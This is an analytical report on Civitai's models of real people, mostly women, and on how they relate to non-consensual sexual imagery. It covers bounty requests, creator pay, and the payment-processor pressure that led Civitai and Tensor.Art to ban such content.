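Hawkins and colleagues judged the gender of the people depicted by the roughly 2,080 real-person models in this hand-checked set. About 96% of the models depicted women, and on Civitai those models received 98% of the downloads. Of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two a mixed group. Forty-six of the 100 depicted people from film and television, 25 musicians, 14 performers in pornography and 13 internet personalities.

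The 96% figure comes from the hand-checked set, which excludes models with fewer than 250 downloads. Men may be somewhat more common among all uploads. Wei and colleagues identified the occupations of people named in real-person models and counted 3,916 models of actresses and 717 of actors, so men made up about 15% of that group. Models of men may be more likely to fall below the download cutoff. Women are a large majority in both counts. Political fakes are rare by comparison, with only 841 pictures of politicians in the 2023 data.

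Many of the people depicted are hardly famous. The "Celebrity" models include 1,165 tagged for Instagram, 504 for YouTube, 317 for Twitch and 287 for TikTok, and one depicted a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Wang and colleagues found 16 models whose makers stated in the description that the training pictures came from a named person's social media. One maker had collected pictures from a woman's OnlyFans, X, Instagram and Reddit accounts.

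Researchers also have more trouble counting private people than celebrities. Wagner and Cetinic used three language models to identify the person behind each adapter. They kept a result only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. This left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group, and pornographic performers were the second largest among the women. The list would leave out private people, such as someone's former girlfriend, because a language model can recognise only people with a public record.

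The difficulty of training a model offers a private person little protection. Hawkins and colleagues took their figures of 20 pictures and 15 minutes, on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, from model descriptions and online tutorials. For ethical reasons, they did not create any pictures with real-person models themselves. The figure of 20 pictures seems well supported, since many makers mention it and a guide on Civitai recommends 20 to 30, although some of the most popular models used about 200. The 15 minutes and the 24 gigabytes come from the title and advertising of a YouTube video. Cards with that much memory are expensive, and most laptops lack one. But even if training took several hours, anyone with a public Instagram account has probably posted enough pictures for it.

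### Signs of sexual intent

*Non-consensual intimate imagery*, or NCII, means sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent. To judge how many of the 34,439 models were meant for making NCII, Hawkins and colleagues looked for warning signs in their tags and descriptions. "Sexy" appeared on 4,998 models (14.5%) and "pornstar" on 2,975 (8.6%). More explicit tags were rare. "Porn" appeared on 221 models, "breasts" on 85, "nude" on 77 and "nsfw" on 46. Together these tags cover at most 24% of the models, and less if some models carry more than one.

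Some of those models may be harmless. A "sexy" tag can refer to an evening dress, "pornstar" describes the person's job, and some descriptions mention pornography only to ask users not to make it. Broader search terms are even weaker evidence. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face under terms associated with abuse, but these include "realistic" and "girl", and the paper acknowledges that no single term confirms a model's purpose.

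Other makers had a reason to hide a sexual purpose. Civitai's rules at the time "strictly prohibited" "portraying people in any mature or suggestive context", but in practice this applied to the pictures on the site. The rules did not clearly forbid making a model of someone without their consent, so a maker could comply by choosing modest sample pictures. In one description, the maker explained that the model had been trained on NSFW pictures and that its output would lean that way. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent from the person depicted in any description they examined.

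Wei and colleagues found some statistical evidence across the site that deepfake models have a sexual purpose. In their data, 29% of models with deepfake-related tags also had NSFW tags, compared with 13% of other models. However, most models with deepfake-related tags had no NSFW tags.

People can still make sexual images with a model of a real person that has no sexual tags, by combining it with an adapter for nudity. Gorwa and Veale point out that Civitai made this easy by hosting both kinds of model side by side, even though its rules forbade the resulting pictures. Some appeared on the site anyway. Of the gallery images that users had made with models of actresses by December 2023, about 10% carried Civitai's own NSFW label. The tags can therefore identify makers who were open about a sexual purpose, but they can't be used to estimate how many models people used for one.

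### From downloads to pictures

The figure of 15 million downloads does not measure how many abusive pictures people made. By December 2023, the 13,516 models with Civitai's real-person flag had averaged 582 downloads each, or about 7.9 million in total. Users had posted 149,227 pictures made with them, one for every 53 downloads. Civitai did not allow sexual pictures of real people, so anyone who made them had good reason not to post them there. The posted pictures are therefore probably least informative about the most harmful use.

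Real-person models were also less popular than others. Models without the real-person flag averaged 1,539 downloads, almost three times as many as models with it. Models labelled NSFW averaged 3,843, against 1,156 for those without that label. In the hand-checked set a year later, real-person models again had a smaller share of downloads than of models on both sites. One explanation is that each model shows a single person, so it interests only people who want pictures of her, though thousands of such models can still affect thousands of women.

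Average downloads per model seem to have fallen, from 582 in December 2023 to 433 a year later, even though many of the models had been online longer by then. The size of the fall is uncertain because the two figures come from different labels and deleting a model removes its downloads from the total. If demand alone had driven the uploads, downloads per model should have risen first, but the figures show no sign that demand was outpacing supply.

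### The people who make them

A few accounts supplied much of the material. The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts, which uploaded an average of about 12 each. One account uploaded 975, while half uploaded just one.

Wei and colleagues mapped who followed whom among 214,218 Civitai users to test whether creators of NSFW or real-person content held a special position on the site. They compared active creators who had shared at least three such items with those who had not. The median model maker in the first group had 1.5 times as many followers as the median model maker in the second. For people who posted images, the median was six times as high. Creators in the first group also more often linked separate parts of the network. On a measure that gives more weight to influential followers, the groups differed by less than 1%.

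*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) summarises this as creators of abusive content gaining prominence. However, Wei and colleagues had only a single snapshot, so they could not tell whether creators gained their followers before or after posting the content. Their comparison also does not separate subject matter from volume of output. Someone who posts 500 pictures is more likely than someone who posts four to have three NSFW ones among them, and also more likely to attract followers. Nearly three quarters of active creators met the NSFW threshold, so the rest may simply have posted less.

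Makers of real-person models had more followers than people who shared neither kind of content, yet those models received fewer downloads, favourites and tips than average. The number of models they made may also explain this difference, since a maker with dozens of models can build an audience even if each one is only modestly popular. Popularity per model would have given such a maker little reason to choose real people as a subject, but some makers were motivated by payment, which Civitai let users offer for a model of a particular person.

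## Paid requests on Civitai

In late 2023, Civitai launched bounties, which are public requests with a reward attached. Researchers at Indiana University collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Their 2026 analysis measures what people asked for, which the studies of uploads and downloads could show only indirectly.

### From request to award

To post a paid request, called a bounty, a requester writes a title and description and chooses what to ask for, such as a LoRA adapter, a picture or a video. The requester can also add example pictures. The requester offers a reward in Buzz, Civitai's on-site currency, which cost a dollar per 1,000 at the time, and other users can add to it. Makers submit entries, and the best one wins the Buzz. Salad, a company that offered Buzz in its online store, presented bounties as a way for people to get something made when they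 lack the time or knowledge to make it themselves.

A paid request, or bounty, removes most of the remaining technical difficulty of getting a model of a real person. In November 2023, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many of the first bounties were for models of celebrities and influencers, nearly all of them women. At least one was for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online. Michele Alves, an Instagram influencer who was the subject of another bounty, told 404 Media that she was very afraid of what this could become and did not know what she could do about it.

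A bounty is a contest, so one small reward can lead several makers to each train an adapter for the same request. Only the winner can count on being paid, but the others can still publish their adapters.

The contest also had loopholes. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the site's changelog, lists an October 2026 fix for a fault that let people enter their own bounties or award the Buzz to their own entries. Later that month, Civitai stopped rewarding entries whose files already belonged to another creator's model. If people used these loopholes during the study period, some of the recorded rewards went to copied work or back to the people who offered them.

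### What people asked for

About 62% of the bounties (2,984) were for a LoRA adapter, which the requester could use repeatedly, and 30% (1,475) were for pictures.

The Indiana researchers classed 48% of all bounties as NSFW. The share was highest for video, at 69%, followed by whole models at 56%, pictures at 49% and adapters at 47%. Civitai's own image ratings accounted for most of these, marking 43% of all bounties as NSFW. The researchers used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to assign each of the other 2,752 bounties a theme based on its title, description and pictures. The model checked first for a real person, then for sexual content, and only then for themes such as art styles or clothing.

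The researchers compared the model's choices with a human annotator's on a sample of 150 bounties. Overall agreement was good, at 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model did much worse on sexual content, scoring 0.58 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. This has little effect on the total, because the model's judgements account for only about five of the 48 percentage points.

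The next largest theme was fictional characters, at 30%. This excludes sexual requests for such characters, which were counted as NSFW because each bounty could have only one theme. Much of the NSFW demand may therefore involve fictional people, as with the pictures in Civitai's gallery.

The NSFW share of weekly bounties rose steadily and kept rising after passing half by September 2024, so by this measure the site drifted towards sexual content. Part of the later rise may be a side effect of Civitai's August 2024 ban on bounties for real people, since nearly all such bounties in the study were labelled safe for work. Removing all 299 of them from the dataset would raise the overall NSFW share from 48% to 51%. The ban cannot explain the rise before August, and its later effect was probably smaller than three percentage points because some bounties for real people continued.

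### Requests for real people

Among the bounties that Civitai had not rated NSFW, GPT-4.1 flagged 315 as requests to depict a real person. A human annotator checked each one and rejected 16. OpenAI's models refused to process the most explicit pictures, so for the NSFW bounties the researchers submitted only the titles and descriptions. This produced 31 possible cases, of which they rejected seven.

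| Person requested | Safe for work | NSFW | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 266 | 23 | 289 |
| Man | 30 | 1 | 31 |
| Non-binary person | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Several people or unspecified | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 299 | 24 | 323 |

The figure of 24 is probably too low, because a search of the text alone could have missed requests that included a woman's photograph but not her name. The safe-for-work label describes only the request, so the requester may still have had a harmful purpose. Requesters had the same reason as makers to hide a sexual purpose.

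Women were the subject of 89% of these requests, compared with 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models in Hawkins and colleagues' count. Actors and actresses were by far the largest group, followed by influencers, adult performers, artists and models.

Three requesters said they wanted a model of themselves. In a fourth case, other users questioned the ethics of the request, and the requester replied that the example pictures showed his wife. Neither the makers nor Civitai had any evident way to check such claims, and the wife had no way to confirm his on the bounty page.

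Real people were the subject of 6.7% of all bounties, compared with about 15% of Civitai's models. This is some evidence against the idea that large unmet demand was driving the uploads. Someone who wanted a model of a famous actress could usually download one, so the remaining requests would tend to be for people whom no maker had yet chosen. A small number of bounties may therefore matter more to private people than to celebrities, because the site is unlikely to have a model of a classmate or former girlfriend until somebody asks for one.

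The 6.7% figure may also be an underestimate, because the researchers could collect only public bounties and would have missed any that moderators had already deleted.

### How concentrated the demand was

The researchers then asked whether a few people were behind most of the requests. They used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists often apply to income. If n people post x₁, x₂, …, xₙ requests, it is

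G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

The numerator adds up the differences in request counts between every pair of people, counting each pair twice. The denominator scales the result by the number of people and the total number of requests. G is 0 when everyone posts equally often and close to 1 when one person in a large group posts everything.

If four people post one, one, one and seven requests, three of the six pairs differ by six requests and the other three do not differ. The differences add up to 18, or 36 when each pair counts twice. Dividing 36 by 2 × 4 people × 10 requests gives a Gini coefficient of 0.45, the same as for real-person requests on Civitai.

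| Type of request | Posted by the most active 20% of requesters | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 56% | 0.45 |
| Safe for work | 53% | 0.41 |
| NSFW | 49% | 0.37 |

(Real-person requests also count in one of the other two rows.)

The differences between the rows are modest. With only 323 real-person requests, a few very active people could account for the higher figure. Uploads of real-person models were spread much less evenly, with one account responsible for 975.

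The researchers suggest that moderators could review requests from frequent posters first. That would be easy to do, but even if Civitai had from the start blocked the most active fifth of users who requested real people, 44% of the requests would have remained. This approach would also miss someone who posts a single request about a person he knows.

### What six dollars can explain

NSFW bounties paid $6.00 on average and the others $5.30. The totals were about $13,800 and $13,500, or roughly $27,000 altogether, which is less than $2,000 a month across the whole site. Rewards varied widely, with a standard deviation of about $10 in both groups, so a few large bounties must have raised the averages, and many others paid well below them.

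The researchers call these sums lower bounds because comments under some bounties suggest that requesters also paid other entrants through unofficial channels. However, the totals may include rewards that requesters offered but never paid. Dividing $13,800 by $6.00 gives 2,300, which is nearly every NSFW bounty in the dataset. Unless almost all of those bounties found a winner, the totals must include some unpaid rewards.

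An extra 70 cents gives a maker little reason to prefer sexual requests. The number of such requests may have mattered more, since anyone who refused them gave up about half the money on offer.

The study does not report the value of real-person bounties separately. At the overall average reward of about $5.60, the 323 requests would have been worth about $1,800. Even if each had produced ten models, bounties would account for less than a tenth of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models on the site. Paying the average reward for each of those models would have cost about $194,000, seven times the value of the whole bounty market. Most people who made models of real people must have done so without a bounty.

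According to Civitai, the first version of its creator programme let only selected creators receive money for the Buzz they earned. Many others could only spend their reward on the site, for example on generating pictures or tipping other users.

On-site credit seems to motivate some people. The site had been giving out Buzz for sharing models and know-how, and in April 2024 it began to charge Buzz for generating pictures. Civitai's *Buzz changes* reports that the numbers of new and active creators then each rose by 50%, and attributes both increases to the rewards programme. The company was also dealing with bots at the time, so some of the new creators may not have been people. The rewards were also for sharing in general, and makers could earn them without entering a contest.

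Recognition is another plausible motive. The winner of a bounty gets public credit for the best entry and may gain followers who download later models. Civitai evidently expects creators to care about status. In October 2026 it introduced nine ranks with badges, along with achievements for what creators publish, sell, judge and win, according to Releasebot. But the Indiana study examined requests and could not establish why anyone answered them. Comparing the number of entries for large and small rewards would help. If $2 bounties attract as many entries as $20 ones, money is probably not the main attraction.

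The requester's motive is easier to understand, because six dollars can buy a file that produces any number of pictures. If its maker publishes the file, other people can use it too. If each of the 323 requests had led to one published model, and each model had been downloaded 433 times, the average for a "Celebrity" model, there would have been about 140,000 downloads, and the requesters would have paid just over a cent per download. This estimate is high, since some requests probably went unanswered and some may have asked only for pictures. Still, bounties could account for very little of the supply and yet spread models of particular people widely for very little money.

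### A notice and a ban

Civitai puts a notice on some bounties for a real person's likeness. The notice says only work-safe images and non-commercial use are allowed, and it gives the person depicted, or a legal representative, a way to request removal. The researchers checked how many of the 323 bounties they had identified carried the notice.

The notice appeared on 256 of the 299 safe-for-work requests (85.6%) and 14 of the 24 NSFW ones (58.3%). The NSFW percentage is imprecise because the group is so small, but the notice was less common on the requests most likely to break the rule. Civitai does not explain how it decides where to put the notice. If it relies on requesters to declare that they want a real person depicted, those with something to hide would be the most likely to leave the declaration out.

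The test measured coverage, so we can't tell from it whether the notice changed anyone's behaviour. The 14 NSFW requests that carried the notice are not encouraging, since each appeared on a page stating that only work-safe images were allowed. The notice also depends on the person depicted finding the page. An actress may have an agent who looks for such things, but a private person would have to know that Civitai exists and that someone there had requested her likeness.

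Between 17 and 22 August 2024, Civitai tightened its terms to prohibit all bounties for depictions of real people. Such requests continued, and the researchers report that both safe-for-work and NSFW examples were still on the site when they wrote their paper. By then, the site-wide ban that 404 Media reported in May 2025 was also in force.

The ban did not eliminate the requests, but it may have reduced them. The published totals do not separate the months before August 2024 from the months after. The researchers have released their data, so a weekly count could show whether requests fell. However, a count based on titles and descriptions would miss requesters who learned to avoid a celebrity's name, so it could fall even if demand had not. Old bounties that stayed online would also be a different failure from new ones that got past the moderators.

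Another weakness of the study is that one person both labelled the sample used to choose the AI model and checked the real-person requests. The researchers did this to limit how many people saw disturbing material. Any consistent bias in that person's judgement would affect the results, although it is usually easy to tell whether a request names a real actress.

### From contests to commissions

Bounties were still running in autumn 2026. On 20 November, Civitai added a second way to pay for custom work. Users can hire an eligible creator directly to make something such as a LoRA adapter or a music video. The site holds the customer's Buzz until the customer accepts the result, then releases it to the creator 48 hours later. Civitai charged no fee for this at launch, according to Releasebot.

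Commissions are more attractive than bounties to creators who work for income, because a creator doesn't risk training a model and then losing the contest. Commissions could also make demand harder to study. Bounties are public, so the Indiana researchers could count them, and other users could challenge the man who said he was asking for a model of his wife. If customers can send their instructions privately, only Civitai and the creator will see who the requested models are meant to depict.

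## Creator pay on Civitai and the loss of card payments

A bounty pays for one commissioned file, but Civitai also pays creators when people use their models. The money comes from users who buy Buzz or a membership, which they could do by card until the site's card processor withdrew in May 2025. In the same week, Civitai banned models of real people, a step it had resisted through almost two years of press criticism.

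### How creators earn

Civitai began with tips, which let users send Buzz to one another. In 2024 it also tried advertising. Under the plan in its *Path to Sustainability*, creators earned Buzz when paying members or people who saw adverts viewed their work. The company soon removed adverts from pages with mature content because the adverts were of poor quality, and about three weeks after the launch dropped them everywhere. This left it heavily dependent on selling Buzz and memberships.

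Creators can also charge for *early access*, a period of at most 30 days when people pay to use a new model before it becomes free. They receive a share of the Buzz that people spend in Civitai's online image generator. According to Releasebot, by autumn 2026 they could also charge for downloading a model or generating pictures with it, and makers of standalone models could add a licence fee for each picture. Civitai capped that fee by the creator's membership tier until August 2026, when it introduced a single cap for everyone.

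Creators can cash out Yellow Buzz, the kind people originally bought. They also earn it from tips and from other people's use of their models. Blue Buzz is a free reward for activity such as reacting to pictures or following other users, and creators can spend it only on the site. Civitai used to reward this activity with Yellow Buzz, but switched to Blue as it prepared to let more creators cash out. It explained in *Evolving Our Creators Program* that pay should follow what users spend, because people can fake engagement.

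Some makers also earn money elsewhere. In a post on Hugging Face, one of them offered supporters access to new releases through Ko-fi, a site for tips and subscriptions. A hub can't cut off this kind of income by ending its own payments for a category of model.

### From a user's card to a creator

Suppose someone pays $16 by card for 16,000 Buzz and makes 1,000 pictures at 16 Buzz each. Civitai's *Creator Compensation* uses a 16-Buzz picture as its example. The picture is made with the standalone model DreamShaper and two adapters, one for the style of Studio Ghibli's films and one for fine detail.

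Creators receive 4 Buzz, a quarter of the price. DreamShaper's maker first gets a quarter of that, or 1 Buzz, and all three makers then split the remaining 3 Buzz equally. In general, if a picture costs C Buzz and uses n models, including the standalone one, each adapter's maker receives 3C/(16n) Buzz. Every extra adapter therefore reduces what the other makers earn.

In Civitai's first creator programme, 1,000 Buzz was worth a dollar, minus a 30% fee. At that rate the $16 would have ended up as follows, before Civitai's own costs for computing and card processing:

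| Recipient | Buzz for 1,000 pictures | Cash value |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of DreamShaper | 2,000 | $1.40 |
| Maker of the style adapter | 1,000 | $0.70 |
| Maker of the detail adapter | 1,000 | $0.70 |
| Civitai | 12,000, plus the fee | $13.20 |

The user can add a tip, set by default to 25% of the price and split evenly among the makers. With the default tip, the 1,000 pictures would cost $20, and the maker of the style adapter would receive $1.63 instead of 70 cents.

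Most creators could not join the first programme, because Civitai could afford to admit only about 50 people. The company was losing money every month. It had also promised to pay a fixed price for Buzz, including Buzz it had given away, so each new member could cost it more than users had paid in.

The replacement, whose terms took effect on 28 February 2025, shares out a fixed sum. Each month Civitai sets aside part of the previous month's revenue, and creators "bank" the Yellow Buzz they want to exchange. If the pool is P dollars, a creator banks b Buzz and everyone together banks B, the creator receives

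P × b/B

In Civitai's example, a creator who banks 2% of the total Buzz receives $700 from a $35,000 pool. The price of Buzz is no longer fixed. If creators banked 50 million Buzz against that pool, 1,000 Buzz would be worth 70 cents, as before, but if they banked 100 million, it would be worth 35 cents. Under Civitai's *Creator Program – Terms of Service* (2025), banking closes three days before the end of the month. Creators can then withdraw their Buzz, perhaps hoping for a better price later, and each withdrawal raises the value of the Buzz still banked.

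To join, a creator needs a paid membership and a high enough "Creator Score", which reflects activity on the site. Civitai said the new system could admit thousands of people. The system also gave creators a common interest in the site's revenue. Someone who makes only landscape adapters earns more when sexual content brings in more paying users, because those users' money enlarges the pool.

The rules changed again on 1 November 2026. Creators still receive their share of generator spending, but it no longer counts towards what they can bank. The adapter makers in the example could therefore spend their 1,000 Buzz on the site but not exchange it for cash. Buzz from another user still counts, less anything the creator has sent that user, so two accounts can't increase what they can bank by passing the same Buzz back and forth. The change favours tips and prices that creators set themselves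 over a share set by Civitai.

### What the payments reward

The generator share rewards use, and early access rewards novelty, since a creator has to release something new within a month to keep charging for early access. Creators also earned Yellow Buzz for popularity, when others collected their models or posted pictures made with them. In 2025 Civitai announced auctions in which users could promote their favourite models, which gives popular creators another way to stay visible.

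These rewards mostly do not depend on subject, so an adapter earns the same for a picture of mountains as for one of naked bodies. But Civitai pays the generator share only for pictures made on its own computers. 404 Media found that people who made sexual images of real women typically downloaded the adapters and combined them on their own or rented machines. Those pictures earned the adapters' makers nothing from the generator, although the makers could still have earned tips, early-access fees or a following. The payments were therefore only loosely connected to the most harmful use of the models they supported.

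Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, argued more broadly in 2023 that money adds to the incentive to create and distribute such tools, in comments for 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale*. Generator use can pay far more than bounties did. *Peaks, Policies, and Patterns*, a Civitai creator's write-up of their own statistics, records about 246,000 uses of their adapters on one day in April 2025. At one Buzz per use and the old cash rate, that would be worth $172, or about $5,000 over a month of such days, while all of Civitai's bounties together came to less than $2,000 a month. The real sum depends on the price of the pictures and the size of the pool. These adapters adjust things like lighting and realism, so a creator could do well without sexual or celebrity models.

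There is reasonable evidence that pay affects how active people are. When Civitai began charging Buzz to generate images, which gave earned Buzz a value, posts rose by 65% and reactions to other people's content by 60%, on top of the growth in creators. Bots also collected rewards, and Civitai had to cut the ones they abused most.

Evidence that pay changes what people make is much weaker. The share of Civitai's pictures rated above PG rose steeply in the first half of 2024, just as Buzz acquired value. But the rise had begun the previous autumn, and users could earn the same rewards for PG pictures, such as landscapes.

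That year, Civitai announced that a user whose first post of the day contained only NSFW pictures would receive 10 Buzz instead of 25, but it withdrew the change and paid the same for all content. The difference was worth 1.5 cents and might have had little effect. Still, if the change had gone ahead, comparing posts from before and after it would have revealed more about incentives than most of the figures the company published.

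### The card processor leaves

Other businesses put pressure on Civitai before payment companies did. After 404 Media's investigations in 2023, the site added a filter to its image generator that blocked prompts combining certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* found that the filter worked for Taylor Swift and Miley Cyrus but still let through sexual images of other celebrities. OctoML, which supplied computing power for the generator, stopped working with Civitai. The site continued to host models of real people for download.

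According to Civitai's *Civitai Green Gets an Upgrade* (2025), payment processors told the company in January 2025 that it must remove all NSFW content or lose the ability to take payments, and that better moderation would not be enough. This is Civitai's account of a private negotiation, and the company did not name the processors.

In April, Civitai offered narrower restrictions. It banned depictions of incest, self-harm and "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis, along with fetishes involving bodily excretions and pictures of guns pointed at people. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that Civitai also stopped creators from making money from content that showed real people, and made that content harder to find. The models themselves stayed on the site. Civitai had recently started using software that lets staff write a rule, test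 it on hundreds of pictures and apply it without waiting for engineers. In *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), the company said it had put the processors' new categories into effect within hours.

Civitai lost card payments despite the concessions. On 20 May it announced that they would stop on the 23rd, and urged users to buy annual memberships or large packs of Buzz before then, but the processor left on the 22nd. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai attributed the loss to the processor's policy towards AI sites that allow mature content, "not anything users did". It expected cryptocurrency and American bank transfers to be available within about a week, and cards again the following month. It also warned creators that the June pool might shrink and that users would spend less Buzz on their models.

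Some users asked why Civitai didn't reverse the April rules, since they had failed to satisfy the processor. The company answered that specialist processors would not begin talks without those rules.

On the day the processor left, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and picture of a real person. The ban covered celebrities and private people, and applied even to innocent pictures, such as fan art of Indiana Jones that looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) described the change as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and gave the end of that week as the deadline. It also cited the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law on non-consensual intimate imagery signed a few days earlier. The laws may have made the decision easier, but the payment partners' deadline better explains the hurry.

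Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might one day allow it to bring back models of people who had agreed to them. Meanwhile, it had to find the models made without consent. By November 2025 it was running software to detect celebrities, but such software has nothing to match against when a model depicts a private person, such as someone's colleague. 404 Media raised this problem when Civitai announced the ban, and it remains the main gap in the rule.

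The ban immediately affected at least some of its targets. 404 Media saw members of a Telegram channel for making non-consensual sexual images urge one another to save models before they were removed, then complain that many were already gone. One prolific maker of such images wrote that the removals had really affected them. Others had kept copies, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later traced thousands of re-uploads.

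### A second site and a second currency

Card payments did not return in June, and Civitai spent the summer trying gift cards, cryptocurrency and a peer-to-peer payment service. In August it launched Civitai Green, a view of the site that filtered out NSFW content, at an address it had used for checkout pages. On 13 October 2025 it turned Green into a separate platform with its own currency, Green Buzz, which users could buy by card through Stripe, a mainstream payment company. Creators could bank Green Buzz and cash it out, as they did with Yellow Buzz.

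Civitai has credited this to its moderation, arguing that payment partners could see how closely it controlled its content. Moderation was probably a condition, but it can't have been the whole reason, because the main site used the same systems and still had no card payments. Unlike the main site, Green had no sexual content, which is close to what the processors had demanded in January.

The same announcement stopped users from spending Blue Buzz, the free kind, on NSFW pictures, so anyone who wanted to make them on the main site needed Yellow Buzz. Civitai gave two main reasons: payment companies required the change, and bad actors had been using free Buzz to probe its safety systems. Users could still spend Blue Buzz on training adapters, which Civitai classed as safe-for-work "infrastructure". This left a gap, since a user could train an adapter for sexual pictures with free credit and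 then run it at home. By October 2026 the site had narrowed the gap by requiring non-members to use Yellow Buzz for training when their training set included mature pictures.

Civitai also began to pay creators in whichever Buzz the user had spent. On the main site, this made NSFW pictures better paid per use, an effect the company did not discuss. Every use of a model for an NSFW picture now earned its maker Yellow Buzz, which creators could convert to cash, while a use for any other picture might earn only Blue Buzz, which they could not. But users without Yellow Buzz could no longer make NSFW pictures, so fewer such pictures were probably made, and a creator's total income could have risen or fallen. The November 2026 rule removed the difference in pay per use by excluding generator income from banking.

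According to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, civitai.com became the safe-for-work site in April 2026 and mature content moved to a new address, civitai.red, largely because of pressure from mainstream payment processors. Civitai's changelog, as reproduced by Releasebot, shows both sites running later that year, with contest prizes paid in Green Buzz on civitai.com and in the winner's choice of Green or Yellow Buzz on civitai.red. A competitor's advertisement, Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, describes civitai.red as accepting only cryptocurrency. The changelog does mention a cryptocurrency deposit screen, which warns that users cannot recover a deposit below the minimum.

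The split between Civitai's two sites affects how models are presented more than which models are available. Since November 2026, a creator can give one model a different title, description and cover picture on each site, but the files, reviews and download count are shared. Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content, so a payment processor that examines that site will see a clean page, although the same files may have an explicit page on the other site.

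The two sites also have separate rules. In September 2026 Civitai removed civitai.red's ban on sexual content involving mind-altered states, one of the categories it had forbidden in April 2025 under pressure from payment processors. Drugs in sexual content and anything non-consensual remained forbidden. In October it made its rules on minors more explicit on both sites.

### Tensor.Art

Tensor.Art, a rival site that hosts image models and runs a generator, at first benefited from Civitai's new rules. Many creators moved their models there in May and June 2025, helped by a "Civitai Import" feature that copied them over. In July, Tensor.Art announced that within 72 hours it would restrict NSFW content and anything based on real celebrities, and would switch off the import feature. It called the changes temporary and attributed them to "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations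 and regulatory authorities", as quoted in 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025).

The import feature had made it almost effortless to move models from Civitai to Tensor.Art, and Tensor.Art told its users that the feature had also brought it the controversy over Civitai's real-person models. Pressure from payment companies therefore reached Tensor.Art too within about two months, whereas a rule adopted only by Civitai could not have applied to the files there.

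Civitai and Tensor.Art both depended on card payments. Civitai lost card payments and deleted its models of real people, but kept most of its sexual content. Tensor.Art temporarily restricted both kinds of content. It spoke of restoring what it had "hidden", which suggests that it kept the files and could easily make them available again, so its announcement is weak evidence of a lasting fall in supply.

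### Before and after

A few figures allow a rough comparison of Civitai before and after the changes. The first comes from the company, and the others from *Peaks, Policies, and Patterns* and its follow-up, *Beyond the Peak* (2025).

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who bought Buzz in a month | 29,500 (April 2025) | 13,800 (September 2025) | −53% |
| Pictures published in a month | 6.15 million (March 2025) | 5.50 million (June 2025) | −11% |
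| Daily uses of one creator's adapters | 245,739 (24 April 2025) | 180,638 (early June 2025) | −26% |

The fall in the number of buyers is the clearest sign that losing card payments hurt Civitai, though spending may have fallen by more or less than half. Some regular customers had also stocked up on Buzz in May, at Civitai's suggestion, and may not have needed to buy more by September.

Activity fell much less. The number of pictures published per day fell by about 8% between March and June. June's total was also close to the 5.54 million that Wagner and Cetinic had counted for December 2024, so March may have been an unusually busy month. *Beyond the Peak* also reports that publication over the first four days of July was 12% lower than over the same days of the previous four months, but the Fourth of July holiday may explain part of that drop.

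The creator's own figures are the hardest to interpret. The "before" value is from their best day ever, so almost any later period would look poor next to it. The article reports a 20% fall, but its numbers give 26%. The decline became clear from 8 May, two weeks before the processor left, so the loss of cards can't have started it. The April rules might have, since the creator believes stricter filters made even permitted models harder to find.

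Two other changes could have reduced the number of buyers by September even if Civitai had kept card payments. At the end of July, Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, prohibited sexually explicit uses of its models, and Civitai removed the company's core models from its generator, as it explained in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). Civitai also closed to British visitors that summer because of the UK's Online Safety Act.

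None of the figures separates sexual pictures from others, or models of real people from other models, so they can't establish whether the loss of income changed what creators made. The best time to test this was from late April to 22 May 2025, when Civitai still allowed models of real people but they no longer earned their makers money. A collapse in uploads during those weeks would suggest that makers had been working mainly for the money rather than for status or to meet demand. But four weeks is a short time, and Civitai had made the models harder to find at the same moment, which would have complicated the result. The large published counts of real-person models stop months before this period.

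The ban itself reveals little about incentives. Civitai deleted the models, so their number would have fallen whatever their makers wanted.

### Payment companies as regulators

The argument in favour of payment companies is that their pressure worked. Press criticism from 2023 onwards led Civitai to add filters to its generator, but the number of real-person models available for download more than doubled in the year to December 2024. Once payment partners made removal a condition, Civitai removed the models within days. Tensor.Art followed less than two months later. A country's law binds only the sites it can reach, but nearly every commercial hub wants to accept cards, and payment companies can act without waiting for a legislature.

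The women depicted had few other ways to make the site act, since they could request removal only of models they had found. The ban made the site responsible for finding the models.

The objection is that the same power also affected a great deal of lawful material. According to Civitai, processors wanted all NSFW content removed, including drawings of imaginary adults, which harm no identifiable person. Much of the site's sexual material is probably of this kind. The April rules also covered hypnosis and pointed guns, which appear in many mainstream films, and the creators who depicted them had broken no law.

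Those creators also had no one to appeal to. Civitai never named the processor that cut it off, and the affected users had no published standard to read and no hearing at which to dispute it. A legislature that banned the same pictures would have to publish the law and defend it in court. Even Civitai seems to have been unsure what would satisfy the payment companies, since it adopted one set of rules in April, lost card payments anyway, and then had to tighten its rules further to continue talks with other payment companies.

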